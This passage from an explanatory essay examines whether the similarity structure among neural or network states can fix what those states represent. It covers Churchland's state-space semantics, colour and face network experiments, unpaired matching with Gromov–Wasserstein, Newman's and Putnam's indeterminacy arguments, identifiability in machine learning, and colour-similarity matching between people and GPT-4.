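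The same difficulty arises when we compare two people. Churchland could say that their states have the same meaning if the states occupy the same position in the same space. But Fodor and Lepore thought that two spaces are the same only if their axes have the same meanings, and they wrote that deciding when axes do is "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again".

People also have different numbers of neurons, so one person's space may have axes that another's lacks. Even two networks of the same size may have no axes that we can match by name. In the face network, the pictures that would most strongly activate single hidden units looked like whole faces, not noses or chins.

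Fodor and Lepore also objected that the theory is *holistic*, meaning that the content of each thought depends on the content of all the others. What you mean by "cat" would depend partly on what you mean by "lightbulb". Since no two people share all their thoughts, no two people would mean quite the same thing by a word. Fodor and Lepore argued that this would make communication and language learning impossible. Laakso and Cottrell accept that meanings depend on relations to other meanings, but hold that we could find out whether two people's relations are similar.

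### Churchland's reply: compare the shapes

In 1998 Churchland stopped relying on the axes and said instead that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other points that have content. As Townsend explains, we can draw lines between all the prototypes in a network's hidden layer to make a solid shape, usually in many dimensions. Churchland imagined two networks that sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, Andersons, Wilsons and McCoys. Their shapes might differ in position and angle, but if we can move and turn one to fit over the other, the corners that meet have the same content. He thought we would need no shared reference point to do this, because the shapes generally fit in only one way.

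He also proposed a score for the fit, in which $AB$ is the length of a line in one network and $A'B'$ is the length of the corresponding line in the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \text{average}\left[\frac{|AB - A'B'|}{AB + A'B'}\right]$$

The score is flawed because it depends on size as well as shape. If every line in the second network is twice as long as its counterpart in the first, the shapes are identical, but each fraction equals one third and the score is only 0.67.

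Fodor and Lepore answered in 1999 that an extra unit adds an extra dimension of meaning, so networks of different sizes can't share contents. "Wet and drinkable" differs from "wet, drinkable and H₂O". This seems to miss that Churchland had changed his mind and no longer gave each unit its own meaning. He made content depend on both shape and causal relations between the states and stable features of the world, and a similarity matrix does not record those causal relations.

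### Colour networks with different inputs

Churchland supported his reply with experiments by Laakso and Cottrell, who had trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received measurements of the light each sample reflected, and the researchers encoded these in different ways to imitate species with different sense organs. One encoding used 12 decimal numbers, another used 96 binary digits, and a third represented each measurement as a smooth bump of activity across five units. A fourth gave the network only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, instead of the measurements. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting each network from different random weights.

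To compare two networks, they measured the distance between every pair of samples in each hidden layer, which gives 196,251 distances per network. They then calculated the correlation between the two lists:

$$\text{similarity}(X,Y) = \text{corr}\big(\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert,\; \lVert \mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\rVert\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ are the two networks' activation patterns for sample $i$. The correlation stays the same if we shift, rotate, reflect or uniformly enlarge either space, and the spaces can have different numbers of axes.

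In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task, but the rest developed very similar arrangements.

| What was compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Networks with the same encoding and different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Networks with different encodings of the light | Above 0.8 |
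| Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units and the same encoding | 0.93 on average |
| Hidden layers and their own inputs, for light measurements | 0.23 on average |
| Networks given light and networks given list numbers, second experiment | About 0.3 |

The low correlation with the inputs suggests that the networks had reorganised the samples instead of copying them. Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller paper in 2000, and Townsend repeated its experiments with similar results.

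The agreement between "species" is less impressive because most of their encodings of the light were already similar before training. The decimal and bump encodings were almost perfectly correlated, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the list numbers arranged the samples in an unrelated way, and networks given those numbers agreed less well with the others. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the figure of 0.3 mainly to shorter training.

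Laakso and Cottrell's method also needs labels. To compare the distance between samples 17 and 40 in two networks, a researcher must know which point in each network came from sample 17 and which from sample 40. They state this assumption. The experiments show that different networks can arrange the same colours similarly, but nobody used the arrangement to find out which state represented which colour.

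Neuroscientists make a similar comparison to relate brain recordings to computer models. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced the method of the same name. A researcher often can't tell which unit in a model corresponds to which neuron in a brain. She can instead show both systems the same pictures, make a similarity matrix for each system and compare the matrices. She knows which rows correspond because each row represents a known picture.

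Even with the rows correctly paired, similar matrices can come from systems that respond to different things. Suppose one system sorts animals by body shape and another by fur. If the pictures show only cats, dogs and snakes, both systems may group the cats with the dogs and put the snakes far away. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences about mechanism can help explain why comparisons between primate vision and artificial networks have produced contradictory findings.

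### Matching without pairs

Churchland's idea of fitting one shape over another is more ambitious, because it doesn't require the researcher to know which corners correspond. A precise version is *unpaired matching*, which finds the corresponding states in two systems from each system's internal relations alone. Let $A_{ij}$ be the similarity between concepts $i$ and $j$ in a labelled reference system, and let $B_{kl}$ be the similarity between states $k$ and $l$ in an unlabelled one. An assignment $\pi$ gives each concept a different state. The best assignment minimises the summed squared difference between the two matrices:

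$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i<j}\left(A_{ij} - B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

Suppose the reference system has states for "cat", "dog", "horse" and "car", and the unlabelled system has four states called $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$. This table compares two ways of matching the two sets of states, using invented similarities. Both match $s$ to "horse" and $q$ to "car".

| Known pair | Known similarity | If $r$ is cat and $p$ is dog | Squared difference | If $p$ is cat and $r$ is dog | Squared difference |
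|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.80 | $r$–$p$: 0.78 | 0.0004 | $p$–$r$: 0.78 | 0.0004 |
| cat–horse | 0.50 | $r$–$s$: 0.52 | 0.0004 | $p$–$s$: 0.61 | 0.0121 |
| dog–horse | 0.60 | $p$–$s$: 0.61 | 0.0001 | $r$–$s$: 0.52 | 0.0064 |
| cat–car | 0.10 | $r$–$q$: 0.12 | 0.0004 | $p$–$q$: 0.19 | 0.0081 |
| dog–car | 0.20 | $p$–$q$: 0.19 | 0.0001 | $r$–$q$: 0.12 | 0.0064 |
| horse–car | 0.30 | $s$–$q$: 0.31 | 0.0001 | $s$–$q$: 0.31 | 0.0001 |
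| **Sum** | | | **0.0015** | | **0.0335** |

There are 24 possible assignments. The one with $r$ as "cat" and $p$ as "dog" has the lowest sum, the one with those two swapped has the next lowest, and the other 22 all have sums above 0.14. So the matching picks out $r$ as the state for "cat", although nobody has shown the unlabelled system a cat.

The similarity between "cat" and "dog" contributes 0.0004 under either assignment, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The choice depends entirely on their similarities to "horse" and "car". In the reference system, "dog" is slightly closer than "cat" to both, and $p$ is slightly closer than $r$ to both $s$ and $q$. If "cat" and "dog" were equally close to "horse" and equally close to "car", the two assignments would tie.

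Fairly small errors can also change the result. Suppose noise in the recording raises $r$'s similarities to $s$ and $q$ by 0.05 each and lowers $p$'s by the same amount. The correct assignment now gives 0.0155 and the swapped one 0.0075, so the method would label the dog state "cat". "Car" is much easier to identify than either animal because it is so unlike everything else.

### How the search works

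We can rewrite the sum to show what kind of problem this is. The squares of the entries in each matrix add up to the same total whatever the assignment, so minimising the squared differences is equivalent to maximising

$$\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

This is a form of the *quadratic assignment problem*, which planners also face when they assign factories to sites. They know how much material each pair of factories exchanges and how far apart the sites are, and they want the assignment with the lowest total transport cost. The problem is hard because the best site for one factory depends on where the others go. Likewise, whether $r$ is a good candidate for "cat" depends on which state we take as "dog".

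Checking every assignment soon becomes impractical, since ten concepts have about 3.6 million and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. No known method solves every large case quickly, so researchers usually rely on approximate methods, which may miss the best assignment.

The *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* uses a related comparison but lets one concept correspond partly to several states. It replaces the assignment with a table $T$, in which $T_{ik}$ is the amount of concept $i$'s weight that goes to state $k$:

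$$\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}\sum_{k,l}\left(A_{ij}-B_{kl}\right)^2\,T_{ik}\,T_{jl}$$

The entries of $T$ can't be negative, and each row and column must add up to a weight chosen in advance. Here $A$ and $B$ usually contain distances instead of similarities, and the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is the square root of the minimum (some authors also halve it). If $T$ pairs each concept with exactly one state and gives all pairs equal weight, the sum is the same as before except for a constant factor. But $T$ can also divide "cat" between two states, which is useful if the unlabelled system has separate states for kittens and adult cats.

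Both methods get the word "cat" from the reference system, and they return a best match whether or not the two systems represent the same things. If $r$, $p$, $s$ and $q$ stood for a violin, a viola, a guitar and a potato, and had the similarities in the table, the matching would still label the violin state "cat".

### Networks that recognise the same faces differently

Unpaired matching can succeed only if the two systems arrange their concepts in similar ways, and Townsend found that successful networks don't always arrange them similarly. He trained networks to recognise people in two sets of photographs, one with 8 pictures of each of 10 people and the other with 11 pictures of each of 15 people. He compared the networks using Laakso and Cottrell's method, first with all the photographs and then with only the prototype for each person.

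Networks with 80 hidden units agreed well on both measures. For the set with 10 people, the average correlation was 0.94 for all photographs and 0.81 for the prototypes. In networks with between 5 and 25 hidden units, the correlation was 0.83 for all photographs but only 0.07 for the prototypes. These smaller networks identified people accurately, but they hardly agreed on which people were close to each other.

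The figure for all photographs is probably high because any network that recognises ten people tends to put pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people further apart. That contrast can produce a high correlation even if the networks arrange the people in unrelated ways. Laakso and Cottrell also compared all their colour samples instead of the five prototypes, so the same effect may have raised their figures. However, Townsend's colour networks developed consistent arrangements that matched human judgements of how colours are related.

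One possible reason for the difference is that the colours are related to one another by the light they reflect, whereas a network can tell ten people apart without putting them in any order. "Cat" may be more like the colours in this respect, because cats share more with dogs than with cars.

The face networks are a problem for the claim that a state's position determines its content. Suppose two of the small networks both recognise Anna, but one puts her close to Ben and the other close to Carla. A strict structural theorist would have to say that their states for Anna have different contents. Nicholas Shea proposed in 2007, as Townsend summarises it, that content belongs instead to clusters of activation points, and that a cluster stands for the category with which it is most strongly associated. On that view, both networks can represent Anna wherever they put her. But to find that association,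 a researcher needs to know whose photographs produced the points, which again requires labelled inputs.

### Resembling the world

A match between two systems can show at most that their contents are the same, because it doesn't explain how either system got its contents. Some structural theorists therefore compare a system with the world instead. They hold that a set of states represents animals because the relations among the states resemble the relations among the animals.

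Moisl defends a strong version of this view in *Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism*. He trains a network to reproduce 144-pixel black-and-white pictures of the 26 letters of the alphabet after passing them through a smaller hidden layer. The hidden-layer states for the letters cluster much as the pictures do. Moisl argues that such states are about things outside the system without anyone having to interpret them.

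Moisl compares the network to principal components analysis and says that every linear transformation preserves structure. Linear transformations do preserve addition and scaling, but they don't necessarily preserve distances. Stretching one axis by a factor of ten, for example, can move two nearby points far apart. In Moisl's own example, reducing the letter data from 144 dimensions to 50 didn't change the grouping, but reducing it to 3 changed the grouping substantially.

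Even a perfect resemblance might not explain why the states are about letters, because any other 26 things with the same distances between them would fit equally well. Moisl can answer that the letters caused these states and the other things didn't, but then causation determines what the states are about. Resemblance could still determine how the states represent the letters. Similarly, Facchin suggests in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that people's practices may make a map represent a particular place, while its shape determines how it represents that place.

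### The system has to use the structure

Resemblance is also easy to find, because with a sufficiently unnatural choice of parts and relations we could match a brain's states to almost anything, much as an unrestricted alignment map can make a network fit almost any algorithm. In a 2018 book, Shea therefore required that the structure be *exploitable* by the system itself. Facchin uses the example of a map to explain how resemblance is connected with success. Other things being equal, a traveller is more likely to reach her destination if the map's layout closely resembles the terrain.

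It is less obvious how a brain could use distances in activation space. A map shows all its towns at once, but a population of neurons produces only one pattern at a time, so when the cat pattern occurs, the dog pattern isn't there to compare it with.

The connections to later neurons may provide a way. Suppose a later neuron adds up its inputs with weights $\mathbf{w}$. Its responses to two patterns $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ can't differ by more than the distance between the patterns multiplied by the length of $\mathbf{w}$:

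$$|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y}| \le \lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\rVert$$

If a cat has scratched a child and these connections now make her cautious around cats, she will tend to be cautious around dogs too, because their pattern is nearby, but she may not become cautious around cars. This helps her if animals with similar patterns behave alike. A researcher could test whether the distance matters by moving the dog pattern closer to the cat pattern and checking whether more of her caution carries over. But if later neurons respond only to which cluster a pattern falls in, the distances between clusters may make no difference to what she does, even though a researcher can measure them.

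### Has anyone observed a structural representation?

Facchin argues that neuroscientists haven't observed any structural representations in the brain. He uses a widely accepted definition by Paweł Gładziejewski, which sets four conditions for a physical state or structure to be the vehicle of one:

1. It has a structure similar to that of its target, the thing it represents.
2. This similarity guides what the system does about the target.
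3. It can still guide the system when the target isn't present.
4. The system can detect when the representation is wrong.

For the structures to be similar, there must be a one-to-one mapping between some parts of the vehicle and some parts of the target. There must also be a relation $R$ between the vehicle's parts and a relation $R^*$ between the target's parts such that

$$v_a \, R \, v_b \;\rightarrow\; t_a \, R^* \, t_b$$

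On a map, $v_a$ and $v_b$ might be two dots and $R$ might be "is to the left of". The terrain then has two towns, $t_a$ and $t_b$, with $t_a$ west of $t_b$. Facchin describes two ways this correspondence can fail. A single dot might stand for both Paris and Rome, or the map might show Rome north of Paris.

Facchin considers single neurons, maps in the cortex and activation spaces, and concludes that none of them meets the conditions. Single neurons show why the one-to-one mapping is demanding, since a neuron that responds to a mixture of properties is, taken alone, like the dot that stands for two cities. A structural theorist would probably reply that the relevant parts are patterns across many neurons, but Facchin also rejects activation spaces, which consist of such patterns.

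His conclusion is about what researchers have observed so far, so they could still observe a structural representation later. But he is arguing against philosophers who say that structural representations are working parts of the brain's mechanisms and are therefore observable. He thinks these philosophers must give up either representations or their commitment to mechanistic explanation.

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, respond that critics like Facchin look for isolated similarities, whereas a brain can use many correspondences at once and check them against each other. They compare this to software that reads typewritten text, which can often identify an illegible letter from the letters around it. Similarly, if an animal's appearance suggests a cat but its bark suggests a dog, a brain that compares the two could detect a mistake without an outside observer.

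This would help to meet the fourth condition, although two senses can agree and both be wrong. Mamak and Miłkowski's account of correspondence is also very permissive. Its partial form requires the mapping to hold for only some of the items and categories, so the degree of correspondence matters a lot. They interpret representational similarity analysis as a way to detect such correspondences, but accept that it can't fully describe the mechanism by itself. The analysis compares two matrices calculated by a researcher, so a good match doesn't show that the brain compares anything.

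## How much can structure leave undetermined?

The similarities in the four-concept example fit a violin, a viola, a guitar and a potato as well as they fit a cat, a dog, a horse and a car. Several philosophers have argued that this problem is general and that relations among states could never determine what the states are about.

### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell proposed that we know nothing about the unperceived parts of the world except their structure. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that we would then know almost nothing about them. In his sense, two systems have the same structure if there is a one-to-one mapping between them like the one in Gładziejewski's first condition, except that it must include every member of both systems and preserve the relations in both directions. In Newman's example of four people, A knows B, B knows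 C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers. Four dots in a ring, with a line between each pair of neighbours, have the same structure, although dots and people are otherwise very different.

Any four things, such as a teapot, a shoe, the moon and last Tuesday, can be matched one-to-one with four dots joined in a ring. If two things count as related whenever a line joins their dots, the four things also form a ring under that relation. Four things make six pairs, so there are 64 ways to choose which pairs are related, and for each way there is a relation among these four things that fits it.

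If any set of pairs counts as a relation, then a teapot and any three other objects stand in some relation with the same structure as the similarities among four neural states. This is a problem for a theorist who says that the states represent four animals because some relation among the animals has that structure. Graded similarities don't help, since we can assign any number to any pair. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that we could then learn from observation only how many things there are.

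Newman considered whether we could exclude contrived relations. Rejecting relations that are only lists of pairs isn't enough, because a relation that isn't just a list can link the same pairs. For example, if four events are named a, α, β and γ, a list linking a to each of the other three contains the same pairs as the relation "has a name from a different alphabet". Newman also argued that we can't count only "important" relations, because we can't rank relations by importance if all we know about them is which things they link. He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested "causal proximity", which holds between events that happen next to each other or overlap. But he acknowledged that once we claim to know one thing beyond structure, it's unclear why we couldn't know others.

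A neuroscientist is in a better position than Russell because she can specify which relations she means, such as the distance between two firing patterns or the similarity people assign to two pictures. These relations might not agree, so whether they do is an empirical question.

Someone still has to choose which relation among the animals to use. A cat is closer to a tiger than to a rabbit by ancestry, but closer to the rabbit by size. The choice brings in information that the recording doesn't contain, unless the recorded animal's behaviour settles it. Shea's requirement that the system exploit the structure would allow that.

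### How "cat" could refer to cherries

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating an argument that Hilary Putnam, the author of the Twin Earth story, developed half a century later. Putnam's argument is about words. In a 1981 book, he gave "cat" and "mat" new referents without changing when the sentence "A cat is on a mat" is true. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, describe the example, in which the new words are "cat\*" and "mat\*" and their referents depend on what the world is like:

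| What the world is like | "cat\*" refers to | "mat\*" refers to | Is a cat\* on a mat\*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees | Yes |
| A cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats | Yes |
| No cat is on a mat | Things chosen so that the answer is no (Putnam brings in quarks) | | No |

"A cat\* is on a mat\*" is therefore true in exactly the same circumstances as "A cat is on a mat". Our world has cats on mats and cherries on trees, so here "cat\*" refers to cherries.

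Putnam also proved that we can do this for a whole language at once. Start with the ordinary interpretation $I$, which gives each name an object, each general word a set of objects and each relational word a set of pairs. Then choose any permutation $\sigma$, a rule that exchanges objects with one another, and define a new interpretation $J$:

$$J(\text{Nana}) = \sigma(I(\text{Nana}))$$
$$J(\text{cat}) = \{\sigma(x) : x \in I(\text{cat})\}$$
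$$J(\text{on}) = \{(\sigma(x),\sigma(y)) : (x,y) \in I(\text{on})\}$$

Holliday's *New Philosophy for a New Millennium* describes a toy version with a cat named Nana. Suppose for simplicity that there are as many cherries as cats and as many trees as mats, and that $\sigma$ exchanges each cat with a cherry and each mat with a tree. Under the reinterpretation by $\sigma$, "Nana is a cat" means that a certain cherry is a cherry, and "No cherry is a cat" means that no cat is a cherry. Both are still true. If Nana was on a mat, her cherry bears the new "on" relation to the corresponding tree, because we defined the relation that way. Words like "not" and "every" keep their meanings, so every sentence in the language keeps its truth value.

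Suppose someone's neural states together represent that cats purr, that Nana is a cat and that no cat is a cherry. If we systematically exchange what the states are about, every representation that was true remains true. Representing the facts correctly is therefore not enough to make a state about cats.

Putnam used the possibility that "cat" refers to cherries to argue against *metaphysical realism*, the view that the world consists of a fixed set of mind-independent objects and has exactly one true and complete description. He thought this view implied that reference is hopelessly indeterminate, and he rejected the view because he found that conclusion absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, he eventually rejected the argument.

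### Causes, natural kinds and anchors

An obvious objection is that cats cause people to say "cat" and cherries don't. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is just more theory, which also needs interpreting. If we add the sentence "'Cat' refers to whatever causes people to use it in a certain way", the permutation also reinterprets "causes" and "refers", so the sentence is still true when "cat" refers to cherries.

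Lewis thinks that this confuses a constraint with a description of it. A causal constraint requires an interpretation to give "cat" a referent that really stands in the causal relation, not just to make a sentence about causation true. A sceptic can keep asking what the words in this answer refer to, and Lewis accepts that the sceptic can't lose a debate under those rules, but the answer may still be correct.

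This reply seems persuasive for neural states. Light from a cat activates the retina and then the cat pattern, and would do so even if nobody had a word for causation.

Lewis preferred a different constraint, which he took from G. H. Merrill. Most sets of objects are arbitrary, but a minority correspond to real similarities and differences in nature, and these make better referents. Lewis treats this as a matter of degree, ranking the silver things above the metal things, the metal things above the green things, and the green things above the "grue" things, though even the grue things are far better than a random collection. An interpretation must then balance the naturalness of its referents against the truth of our beliefs. This constraint counts heavily against "cat\*", which refers to cats or cherries depending on whether there is fruit on a tree.

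Naturalness is less useful for choosing between ordinary alternatives. Cats and dogs are both natural kinds, and perhaps cherries are too. An observer using this constraint would also need to know what kinds of thing the world contains, which she couldn't learn from a recording.

She could instead use an anchor, for example by noting which pattern occurs while a cat is in view. Putnam could call the sentence "This pattern occurred with a cat" more theory, but Lewis's distinction applies again, because the event itself, not her description of it, links the pattern to the cat. Putnam held that nobody can pick out a correspondence between two domains without "independent access to both domains" (quoted in Holliday). Buzsáki's scientist, who sees both the rose and the firing, has this access, and an anchor provides a small amount of it.

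The dispute over metaphysical realism remains unresolved. Putnam described the view that some correspondence simply is reference as a "magical theory of reference", and Holliday reports that each side accuses the other of assuming what it needs to prove. A theory of neural content doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both Newman's proposed solution and Lewis's replies accept that a pattern of relations can't fix reference unless something else limits which relations or referents count.

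### When cat and dog can change places

Newman and Putnam both change the relations along with the things. A researcher who matches two similarity matrices keeps the relations fixed, which excludes most of the alternatives, but some ambiguity can remain. To see how, change the four-concept example so that "cat" and "dog" are equally similar to "horse" and equally similar to "car":

| | cat | dog | horse | car |
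|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| dog | 0.80 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| horse | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.30 |
| car | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1 |

If we swap the first two rows and the first two columns, we get the same table back. Suppose that an unlabelled system has four states with exactly these similarities. Matching still identifies the states for "horse" and "car", but it can't tell which of the other two is "cat". Both assignments have a squared difference of zero, so better recordings wouldn't help. If the two assignments are equally likely, the remaining uncertainty is

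$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Before the matching, there were 24 possible assignments, or about 4.6 bits of uncertainty. The similarities removed about 3.6 bits, leaving 1 bit. This remaining uncertainty is the *representational ambiguity*, written $H(I|R)$, which researchers have also measured in trained networks.

The general rule depends on the structure's *symmetries*. A symmetry is a rearrangement $\pi$ of the concepts that leaves every similarity as it was:

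$$A_{\pi(i)\pi(j)} = A_{ij} \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Leaving everything in place always counts as one symmetry. If a structure has $m$ symmetries, $m$ assignments fit equally well, and if they are equally likely, $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty remain about the whole assignment. The uncertainty about a single state is then $\log_2 k$ bits, where $k$ is the number of concepts the symmetries allow it to match. A structure identifies all its members only if leaving everything in place is its only symmetry.

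Newman's ring of four people has eight symmetries, because we can turn it to four positions and flip it over. Someone who has only the map is therefore missing 3 bits about who is who, and 2 bits about any one dot. If she learns which dot is A, she can identify C as the person A doesn't know, but she still can't tell B from D. How much an anchor helps depends on which of the remaining symmetries it breaks, so learning which dot is C would then tell her nothing new, while learning which is B would also identify D.

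Adding concepts can also break a symmetry. "Kennel" is presumably closer to "dog" than to "cat", so including it would distinguish the two. But adding "kitten" and "puppy" might not help, because we could swap them with each other when we swap "cat" and "dog". A relation with a direction, such as "chases", may distinguish "cat" from "dog" better than another similarity would.

Exact symmetries are probably rare in real recordings, but near-symmetries can also mislead researchers. For example, a little noise caused the matching to label the dog state "cat".

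### What an algorithm can recover without labels

Machine-learning researchers study a related question called *identifiability*. Suppose that independent factors $\mathbf{z}$, such as an animal's furriness and size, generate the data $\mathbf{x}$ through an unknown function, $\mathbf{x} = g(\mathbf{z})$. Could an error-free algorithm recover $\mathbf{z}$ from unlimited unlabelled data?

Let furriness $z_1$ and size $z_2$ each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new factors by rotating the axes through 45 degrees:

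$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new factors are also independent and have the same distribution. A model that uses furriness and size therefore produces the same data as a model that uses these two mixtures, if the second model undoes the rotation before it applies $g$. No amount of unlabelled data could distinguish the two models. The distribution has a symmetry, like the table in which "cat" and "dog" could change places.

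Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this problem also arises beyond normal distributions. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on all the old ones but leave the distribution unchanged. If $g$ can be any function, we can't tell from the data which set of factors is the original. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. They found no reliable way to identify, without labels, which models had separated the factors well, and the random starting point and training settings seemed to matter more than the method.

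The theorem doesn't show that learning without labels is hopeless. It shows that independence isn't enough, and that success depends on some further assumption about the factors or about $g$. *Independent component analysis*, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, shows what different assumptions achieve:

| Assumptions | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Independent factors, any mixing function | Infinitely many mixtures of the factors |
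| Independent normal factors with variance 1, linear mixing | Any rotation or reflection |
| Independent factors, at most one of them normal, linear mixing | The order, sign and scale of the factors |
| Non-linear but reversible mixing, with factors that are independent given a recorded extra variable and vary enough with it | The order of the factors and how each one is measured |

The extra variable in the last row might be the time of each recording. If furriness and size vary by different amounts at different times of day, those changes can separate the two factors without anyone labelling an animal. But time is still information from outside the recorded states, and the method works only if the factors vary with it in the required way.

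Even the best result in the table leaves the recovered variables unnamed. An algorithm that recovers furriness and size perfectly returns two columns of numbers in an arbitrary order. Someone still has to find out which column is furriness, and possibly whether high values mean more fur or less.

### Could your red be my green?

Colour can test how much similarities determine, because people can judge the similarity of thousands of pairs of colours. It is also the subject of a much older thought experiment, one version of which John Locke described. In it, tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, and vice versa. Both people have learned to call tomatoes "red" and grass "green", so it seems that nobody could discover the difference.

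The rule about symmetries limits this possibility, assuming that the two people have the same range of colour experiences and that how alike two experiences are depends only on the experiences themselves. If the two people agree about how alike every pair of objects looks, then the mapping from one person's experiences to the other's must be a symmetry of the colour similarities. Exchanging only yellow and blue is not a symmetry, because a vivid yellow is more like white than a vivid blue is. Exchanging black and white as well might fix that comparison, but the combined exchange would have to preserve all the others too.

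Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, collected similarity judgements for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble telling red from green. No participant judged more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled judgements from groups of 128 people. For each group, they placed the colours in a space that fitted the judgements and measured the distances between them. They then used the Gromov–Wasserstein method to match colours between pairs of groups, running the matching 200 times for each pair of groups and keeping the match with the smallest Gromov–Wasserstein distance. They used the colours' identities only after choosing a match, to count how many of the 93 colours it had matched correctly.

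These are the averages over 20 random pairs of groups:

| Groups compared | Best match is the same colour | Same colour among the best 3 | Same colour among the best 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Within each kind of group, the relations between colours usually narrow a colour down to a few candidates, but they identify the exact shade only about half the time. Typical colour similarities therefore don't seem to have a symmetry that exchanges red and green, which would often have led to red being matched with green.

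Matching between typical and colour-blind groups was close to chance, although their two sets of distances weren't very different. In one example the distances had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two typical groups. Kawakita and colleagues suggest that the matching failed because the colour-blind groups placed reds and greens close together. In their simulations, pairs of structures all had correlations of about 0.7, but the matching ranged from nearly perfect to chance. A correlation between two structures, as used in representational similarity analysis, therefore can't show whether relations alone would identify the items.

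Pooling judgements across people limits what the results show about any two of them, because an average can hide an individual with unusual colour experiences. The researchers estimate that matching one individual to another would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person.

They also say that matching structures are necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. The symmetry argument rests on the assumption that both people's experiences come from the same range. If your colour experiences were entirely different in kind from mine but had the same similarities to one another, our judgements would still match.

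The same research group had already matched people with language models. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), they asked two early OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the same pairs of colours from 0 to 7. The prompt gave each colour as a hex code, six characters that specify amounts of red, green and blue light. For comparison, the researchers calculated distances between the colours in two standard colour systems. RGB uses those three amounts directly, while distances in LAB are meant to reflect how different two colours look to people.

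| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation between dissimilarities | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.38% |

LAB's correlation is almost as high as GPT-4's, but its matching rate is close to chance. GPT-4's ratings therefore weren't simply distances between the codes or distances in LAB. GPT-4's matching rate of 91.4% isn't comparable with the 51% for groups of people, because the comparison with GPT-4 used the average judgements of all the typical participants.

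Allen points out in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that a language model's colour similarities can match ours without the model having conscious experiences of colour. Kawakita and colleagues don't claim that GPT-4 has such experiences. They had no access to its internal states and compared the ratings it wrote, so the match doesn't show that it represents colours internally as people do. The matching used no colour names, but GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of text by people who use them.

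## Can concepts in two artificial networks be matched without paired examples?

Kawakita and colleagues couldn't inspect GPT-4's internal states, but researchers can inspect those of many other networks and try unpaired matching on them directly. They usually work with *embeddings*. An embedding is the vector of activations that a network produces for one item, such as a word, a passage or a photograph.

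### Words in two languages

In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2018), Alexis Conneau and colleagues built bilingual dictionaries from separate collections of text that weren't translations of each other. A model that learns from English text gives "cat" a vector that depends on the words people use around it, and a model that learns from Spanish text does the same for "gato". People write similar things about cats in both languages, so "cat" should lie among its English neighbours roughly as "gato" lies among its Spanish ones. Conneau and colleagues looked for a rotation $W$ (it may also reflect the space) that carries one set of vectors onto the other:

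$$W\mathbf{x}_{\text{cat}} \approx \mathbf{y}_{\text{gato}}, \qquad W^{\top}W = I$$

The program received no examples pairing these two words. A second network, the *discriminator*, was trained to distinguish rotated English vectors from Spanish ones, and the program adjusted $W$ to make this harder. It then treated the clearest matches as provisional pairs and used them to refine $W$. For some languages, the translations were as good as those from methods that began with a dictionary.

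In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2020), Brett Roads and Bradley Love tested the idea by deriving one set of similarities among concepts from text and another from images. They found that the more concepts were paired correctly across the two sets, the better the similarities tended to agree. They argued that matching should get easier as concepts are added, because each concept then has more relations to distinguish it from the others.

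### Translating between text models

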